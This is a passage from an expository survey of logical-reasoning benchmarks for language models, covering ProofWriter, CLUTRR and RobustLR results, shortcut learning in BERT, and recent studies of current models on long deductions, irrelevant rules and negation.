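On 300 ProofWriter questions that needed three to five steps, the system scored 77.33%, while GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting scored 61.33%. Part of that gap comes from the prompts, because Wang and colleagues gave their own system more worked examples. With three examples, step-by-step prompting reached 64.33%. They also tested the system on CLUTRR, where a model has to infer how two people in a short story are related, and replaced one component at a time. For ProofWriter, they replaced components only on five-step questions.

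| Version | CLUTRR | ProofWriter, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.34 | 74.67 |
| GPT-4 translates the whole problem at once | 86.81 | 66.67 |
| GPT-4 selects rules and facts | 82.98 | 73.33 |
| A program draws the inferences | 90.64 | 52.00 |
| Step-by-step prompting only | 83.83 | 53.33 |

When GPT-4 did the selection, the score fell nine points on CLUTRR but little more than one on ProofWriter, where the drop amounts to at most a few questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of individuals involved. A ProofWriter proof usually concerns one person or animal, while a CLUTRR problem requires keeping track of several relatives.

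The third row is also the nearest thing here to a test of the split itself, since GPT-4 does both jobs in separate steps, as in Selection-Inference. On ProofWriter this version beat ordinary step-by-step prompting by 20 points, and on CLUTRR it did slightly worse. So the split could help a great deal without any outside selector, but only where selection was easy enough for the model. (This version kept the sentence-by-sentence translation and the store, which may account for some of the gain.)

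The fall to 52% when a program drew the inferences probably came from errors in the translations, which GPT-4 could ignore because it also had the English. Wang and colleagues take the fall to mean that GPT-4 handles natural wording better. But ProofWriter's sentences come from templates with an exact logical meaning, so a program working from a correct translation would make no mistakes at this step.

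The system also failed to reach an answer by its own method on about a third of questions (31% on CLUTRR and 33% on ProofWriter) and fell back on step-by-step prompting for those. When its own method did reach an answer, it was right every time on CLUTRR and 86% of the time on ProofWriter. The overall ProofWriter score implies that the fallback was right on about 61% of the questions it received there.

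Many of the statements that went to the fallback were probably Unknown. The search ends when a conclusion settles the question, and no correct conclusion can do that if the theory proves neither the statement nor its negation. The test set had equal numbers of each label, so about a third of its statements should have been Unknown, close to the share that went to the fallback. When a search failed, FaiRR always answered Unknown, while this system had GPT-4 reason freely.

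### Current models on long deductions

Wang and colleagues built their system partly because GPT-4 performed poorly when rules were out of order or irrelevant. On CLUTRR questions of five or six steps, step-by-step prompting scored 66% with the rules in order, 64% with them shuffled and 58% with two irrelevant rules added. Their system scored between 74% and 76% across these conditions.

Order alone now seems to matter less in some tasks. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, while fully rewriting them lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11 points. But in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), where the task is to decide whether a set of conditions can all hold together, order made a significant difference,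 and shuffling helped on one type of problem.

Irrelevant rules produce larger differences between the models. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the premises of every problem, used depths from 5 to 20 and added up to 20 rules that share terms with the problem but don't affect the answer. With 20 such rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 99.7% to 98.8% and GPT-5.4 from 98.1% to 96.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 85.9% to 76.6% and the smaller Qwen3-32B from 76.7% to 50.4%. Adding the same amount of meaningless text lowered Qwen3-32B's score by only one point, so the rules themselves caused the loss.

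A model's average accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change. When *Competence-Based Evaluation* added irrelevant material to GPT-5-mini's input, 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so overall accuracy barely moved. A consistency measure like FaiRR's can detect such changes in individual answers.

Two studies got very different results on depth, using tasks that require very different amounts of selection. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, found that most of 16 open-weight models, many of them small, could follow a chain of 128 if-then rules almost without error. Each rule had one condition, and the next rule needed was on the next line. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight leading models on Prolog programs, in which the rules are in random order and a rule usually has several conditions, each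 of which may need its own proof. Most of the models were near chance (50%) beyond depth 10, and GPT-5.5, the best of them, fell to 67% at depth 20. At depth 22 a typical program runs to 62,000 tokens (word fragments), all of it needed for the proof. When the same study held program length fixed for four open models, greater depth still lowered accuracy, and so did greater length at a fixed depth.

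Like FaiRR, many of these models err toward answering that a statement is unprovable or unknown. As the programs grew, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not a proof existed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 answered Unknown to 88% of the False statements with reasoning turned off, and to under 6% with it on. FaiRR's solver has this default written into its code, whereas these models learned it in training.

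Symbolic solvers still help with long deductions, at least when the solver does the whole derivation. A standard Prolog interpreter solves even the largest of Al-Negheimish and colleagues' programs in half a second. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, had language models extract facts and rules from the source text and left the deduction to a solver, which raised accuracy by up to 35 points on multi-step problems in law and formal mathematics. The benefit depends on how well the problem can be translated into a form the solver can use. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that a solver raised GPT-4o's score on hard logic-grid puzzles from 9% to 62%. On science questions that rely on unstated everyday knowledge, having GPT-4o write Prolog cut its score from 82% to 27%.

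Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 an outside selector and left the inferences to the model, but none of these experiments does the same with a current model. The case for that arrangement is narrower than it was in 2024. If a model can translate the rules accurately, a solver can draw the inferences as well as select the premises. The arrangement therefore makes sense only when the translation is too rough for a solver to compute with but still good enough to find the right rule, since a program that selects by matching symbols will also miss rules if the translation is poor.

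## RobustLR: small changes to the logic of a problem

RobustLR tests whether a model has learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. FaiRR's tests of names and adjectives could not show this. Sanyal and colleagues built six test sets of 20,000 items each. In the three contrast sets, they edited a rule that the proof needs, which often changes the answer. In the three equivalence sets, they restated rules without changing what follows from them.

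As with the earlier data, a program generates the theories and uses templates to turn them into English. The rules are about named people ("If Charlie is tall, then Erin is kind"), and some facts describe family relations ("Erin is not the brother of Gary").

### The edits

Suppose a theory contains the fact "Charlie is tall" and the rule "Erin is kind if Charlie is tall", so "Erin is kind" is True. As in the earlier example about Anne, adding "or round" to the condition keeps the answer True, and adding "and round" makes it Unknown. Other edits add a fact about whether Charlie is round, put "not" into the condition or the conclusion, or combine these changes.

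The next table shows every contrast edit. The statement is always "Erin is kind", and the last two columns give the correct answer for each version of the rule's conclusion. The first answer in the first row is for the original theory.

| Rule's condition | Facts about Charlie | Rule concludes "Erin is kind" | Rule concludes "Erin is not kind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie is tall | tall | True | False |
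| Charlie is tall and round | tall | Unknown | Unknown |
| Charlie is tall and round | tall, round | True | False |
| Charlie is tall and round | tall, not round | Unknown | Unknown |
| Charlie is tall or round | tall | True | False |
| Charlie is tall or round | tall, round | True | False |
| Charlie is tall or round | not tall, not round | Unknown | Unknown |
| Charlie is not tall | tall | Unknown | Unknown |

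The equivalence sets use three laws of ordinary logic, and the answer always stays the same:

- Contraposition turns "if p then q" into "if not q then not p". The rule about Charlie and Erin becomes "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall."
- The first distributive law merges "if p then q" and "if p then r" into "if p then q and r".
- The second distributive law merges "if p then q" and "if r then q" into "if p or r then q".

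### Scores on familiar and edited problems

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and several sizes of T5, training them further on examples of the task. They made four training sets of 50,000 examples, one with all three operators and the others with only some of them. They did not fine-tune GPT-3 but gave it three worked examples in its prompt. Three computer science graduate students also judged 30 items from each test set.

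The scores are F1 scores (unrelated to the fact labelled F1 earlier). For a single label, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and R is the share of items with that label that the model identifies. Sanyal and colleagues average this over the labels, giving common labels more weight. They calculate it for each original theory together with its edited versions, so every score includes the original problem, which the models could nearly always solve.

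The fine-tuned models scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on new problems of the same kind as the training data. The table shows how models trained on all three operators did on the test sets.

| | "And" | "Or" | "Not" | Contraposition | First distributive | Second distributive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| T5-Large | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
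| T5-3B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| T5-11B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3 (prompted) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Students | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

RoBERTa averaged 0.47 across the three contrast sets, T5-11B 0.61, GPT-3 0.36 and the students 0.88. Size helped, but even the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored far below the students. More training examples didn't help RoBERTa beyond a certain point, but examples with the right operator did. It scored 0.56 on the "and" set after training on "and" and "not", but 0.39 if its training data contained no "and".

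Contraposition looks like a success, since the fine-tuned models came close to the students' 0.81. But half of each contraposition score comes from the original theory. A model that solved every original and failed every restated version would still score 0.67. On statements that are True or False, RoBERTa and T5-Large scored between 0.72 and 0.75. If they solved nearly all the originals, as they did in the contrast sets, they got only about a fifth of the restated problems right. (The students' score may not include the originals in the same way, so it is hard to compare. Contraposition was their worst set too.)

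The paper gives RoBERTa's contraposition score as 0.79 in two places and 0.40 in a third. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because by the same arithmetic, a model that solves the originals can't score below 0.67.

Training may explain why the models did so badly on contraposition. The published algorithm for generating theories builds proofs only from a rule's condition to its conclusion, so the models had no practice reasoning in the other direction. A model trained this way could learn the same narrow convention that the ProofWriter data follow, and so answer Unknown.

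### Is negation the hardest operator?

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that negation is the hardest of the three operators for the models. Among edits with a single operator, the models scored lowest on those with "not", and adding "not" to an "and" or "or" edit lowered the score further. But the groups of edits also differ in how often the correct answer is Unknown.

| Edits | Unknown answers | RoBERTa-Large | T5-Large | T5-3B |
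|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" only | 0 of 2 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| "Or" with "not" | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| "And" only | 1 of 2 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| "Not" only | 2 of 3 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| "And" with "not" | 3 of 4 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The scores follow the share of Unknown answers more closely than the presence of "not". In the second and third rows, half the answers are Unknown, and all three models did better on "or" with "not" than on "and" without it.

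The results for each label support the same conclusion. On the contrast sets, these three models scored between 0.07 and 0.43 on Unknown items. On True and False items they scored at least 0.88, except for RoBERTa's 0.76 on the negation set.

The low negation scores may mean that the models overlook the word "not", or that they fail to recognize that a rule no longer applies, whatever the reason. The second failure alone would produce scores much like the real ones. A model that always treats the edited rule's condition as satisfied but reads "not" correctly in the conclusion would score 0.60 on the "or" set and 0.33 on the "not" set, close to RoBERTa's 0.61 and 0.37. On the "and" set it would score 0.26, below RoBERTa's 0.44.

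Sanyal and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on this, though for a different purpose. They retrained RoBERTa without Unknown examples and removed the Unknown items from the tests. Negation went from the hardest contrast set to the easiest, with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for "and" and 0.77 for "or". RoBERTa can evidently handle "not" in a conclusion. The retest can't show whether it handles "not" in a condition, because both edits of that kind have the answer Unknown and were removed.

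I think the second reading explains most of the result, because the models also did badly on the "and" edits, which involve no negation. "Not" probably also adds some difficulty, at least for RoBERTa, whose True and False scores were lower on the negation set than on the others. Sanyal and colleagues didn't test FaiRR on RobustLR, so the results don't show whether its knowledge composer makes the same mistake.

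### Shortcuts in the training data

The gap between familiar and edited problems suggests that the models had learned something other than the rules of logic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, reached the same conclusion about BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based. They first showed that BERT was large enough to solve such problems by setting its weights by hand so that it worked through the rules step by step. This version solved every problem in a simple family of theories up to a depth of 10.

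Then they trained an ordinary BERT on problems from the same family, which they generated in two ways. One method draws the rules at random and works out the answers. The other picks the answers first and draws rules that fit them. Either method can produce any problem in the family, so a model that had learned to reason should do equally well on both. After training on rules-first data, BERT answered 95.5% of depth-6 questions correctly on new rules-first problems but only 57.3% on answers-first problems. Training on both kinds didn't solve this, since accuracy at depth 6 fell back to 55.2% on problems from a slightly altered answers-first method.

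One shortcut was the number of rules. Each extra rule makes a given conclusion more likely to follow, and in the rules-first data about 93% of statements were True when the theory had 80 rules. Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for most problems, and accuracy at depth 6 on the answers-first problems rose from 57% to 68%. They had to generate ten times as many examples to remove most of this one shortcut. Balancing just one combination of three features would have taken at least 56 times as many, and there are countless other features, so they consider it infeasible to remove every shortcut.

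Sanyal and colleagues accept that shortcuts matter but argue that they aren't the whole explanation. Their evidence is the retest without Unknown, in which every training theory had equal numbers of True and False statements, so the number of rules or facts could not predict the answer. RoBERTa still scored about 15 points lower than on familiar data, averaging 0.83 on the contrast sets and 0.86 on the equivalence sets.

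Balancing the labels in this way rules out shortcuts that depend on the theory alone, but not those that compare the statement with the theory, such as checking whether the statement's words appear in a rule with or without "not". RoBERTa may therefore still have been using shortcuts, and the remaining gap shows that it had not learned the operators reliably.

### Two follow-ups

Sanyal and Ren next tried to teach models more about logical words. In *APOLLO* (Sanyal, Xu and colleagues, 2022), they continued RoBERTa's general training on Wikipedia sentences that contain words such as "therefore" or "although". The model had to fill in hidden verbs, adverbs, conjunctions and similar words, and decide whether the sentence drew a conclusion or marked a contrast.

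This raised its accuracy on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from public examinations, from 35.3% to 42.1%. On ReClor, which comes from graduate admission tests, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 58.2%, but three rival methods scored higher. Neither set contains controlled edits like those in RobustLR, so the gains could come from better general reading comprehension.

Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) later compared people with GPT-4 in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, asking both whether a passage supports a claim. Overall they were about equal, with F1 scores of 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.73 for people. The researchers then took 400 items from the four data sets where people and GPT-4 differed most and sorted them by the reasoning required. People were slightly better at simple deductions, which take one step and often involve negation or substitution. GPT-4 was well ahead on deductions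 that combine several pieces of information. People's advantage on simple deductions fits the RobustLR results, but the margin was small and the category also includes skills such as knowing what words mean.

### Negation and equivalence in current models

Many smaller models still have the weakness found in 2022. The strongest models in recent studies have largely overcome it when they can reason at length, at least on problems of moderate size.

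He and Roy (2025) tested newer models on 240 RobustLR items and checked the proofs by hand. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o-mini gave a correct proof for 62.1% and GPT-4o for 79.6%. Their own system, *LogicTree*, which chooses a rule, finds any missing facts and then draws the inference, raised this to 87.1% and 97.9%. GPT-4o scored only 71.3% with Selection-Inference, so separating selection from inference was not enough by itself. LogicTree also searches systematically and returns to earlier branches when one fails. These percentages aren't comparable with the F1 scores above, and He and Roy don't separate the results by type of edit.

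Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) provide more direct evidence about rules that no longer apply. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, they deleted a rule that the proof needed. BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, three small models that had solved every original problem, then scored between 25% and 30%. Rewording the rules with several equivalences, including contraposition, left BERT and TinyLlama almost unaffected, though Qwen2 fell to 64.5%. This supports the second reading of the RobustLR results, because deleting a rule lowered scores more than adding negations did. GPT-4o did not show this drop, scoring 79% before the deletion and 82% after it. The test is narrow, however, because all the problems come from a single template.

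In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) made edits much like RobustLR's to FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. They changed "or" to "and" or deleted a "not", then used a theorem prover to find the new answer. They tested seven open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. When an edit changed the correct answer, six of the seven lost between 16 and 29 points. Gemma3-27B still gave the old answer in 28% of these cases and Llama3-8B in 42%. The models may have seen the original questions in training, so some of these errors could come from memory rather than a failure to follow the edit.

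As in the earlier test with irrelevant material, average accuracy hid changes in individual answers. After one edit that left the correct answer unchanged, Gemma3-27B's accuracy on FOLIO was about one percentage point higher, but its answers to 16% of the edited problems had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Results on negation alone are mixed. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most models scoring above 90% overall handled negation well. One exception was GPT-4o, which did no better than chance on three kinds of inference involving negation when given no worked examples. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy varied greatly depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix such as "un-" or with the word "not".

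*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.4, the newest model in these studies, on putting people in order. It compared each problem with an equivalent version that replaced statements like "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy", a simpler change than contraposition. On lists of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 got both versions right or both wrong 79% of the time without reasoning and 99% of the time with high reasoning effort.

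With 2,048 people and high effort, it got 94% of the original problems right but only 65% of the restated ones. That test also changed how the problems were presented, so length may not be the only cause. In a separate test, negation made all four models less consistent. Qwen3.5-27B's results on the two versions agreed 75% of the time after ordinary rewording and 60% when the rewording used negation.

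When current models get Unknown wrong, they often make the opposite mistake and call provable statements unprovable, as several did on the long Prolog programs. A model that does this would score well on a test of only the Unknown items, so it is still useful that RobustLR pairs each one with a provable version of the same theory.
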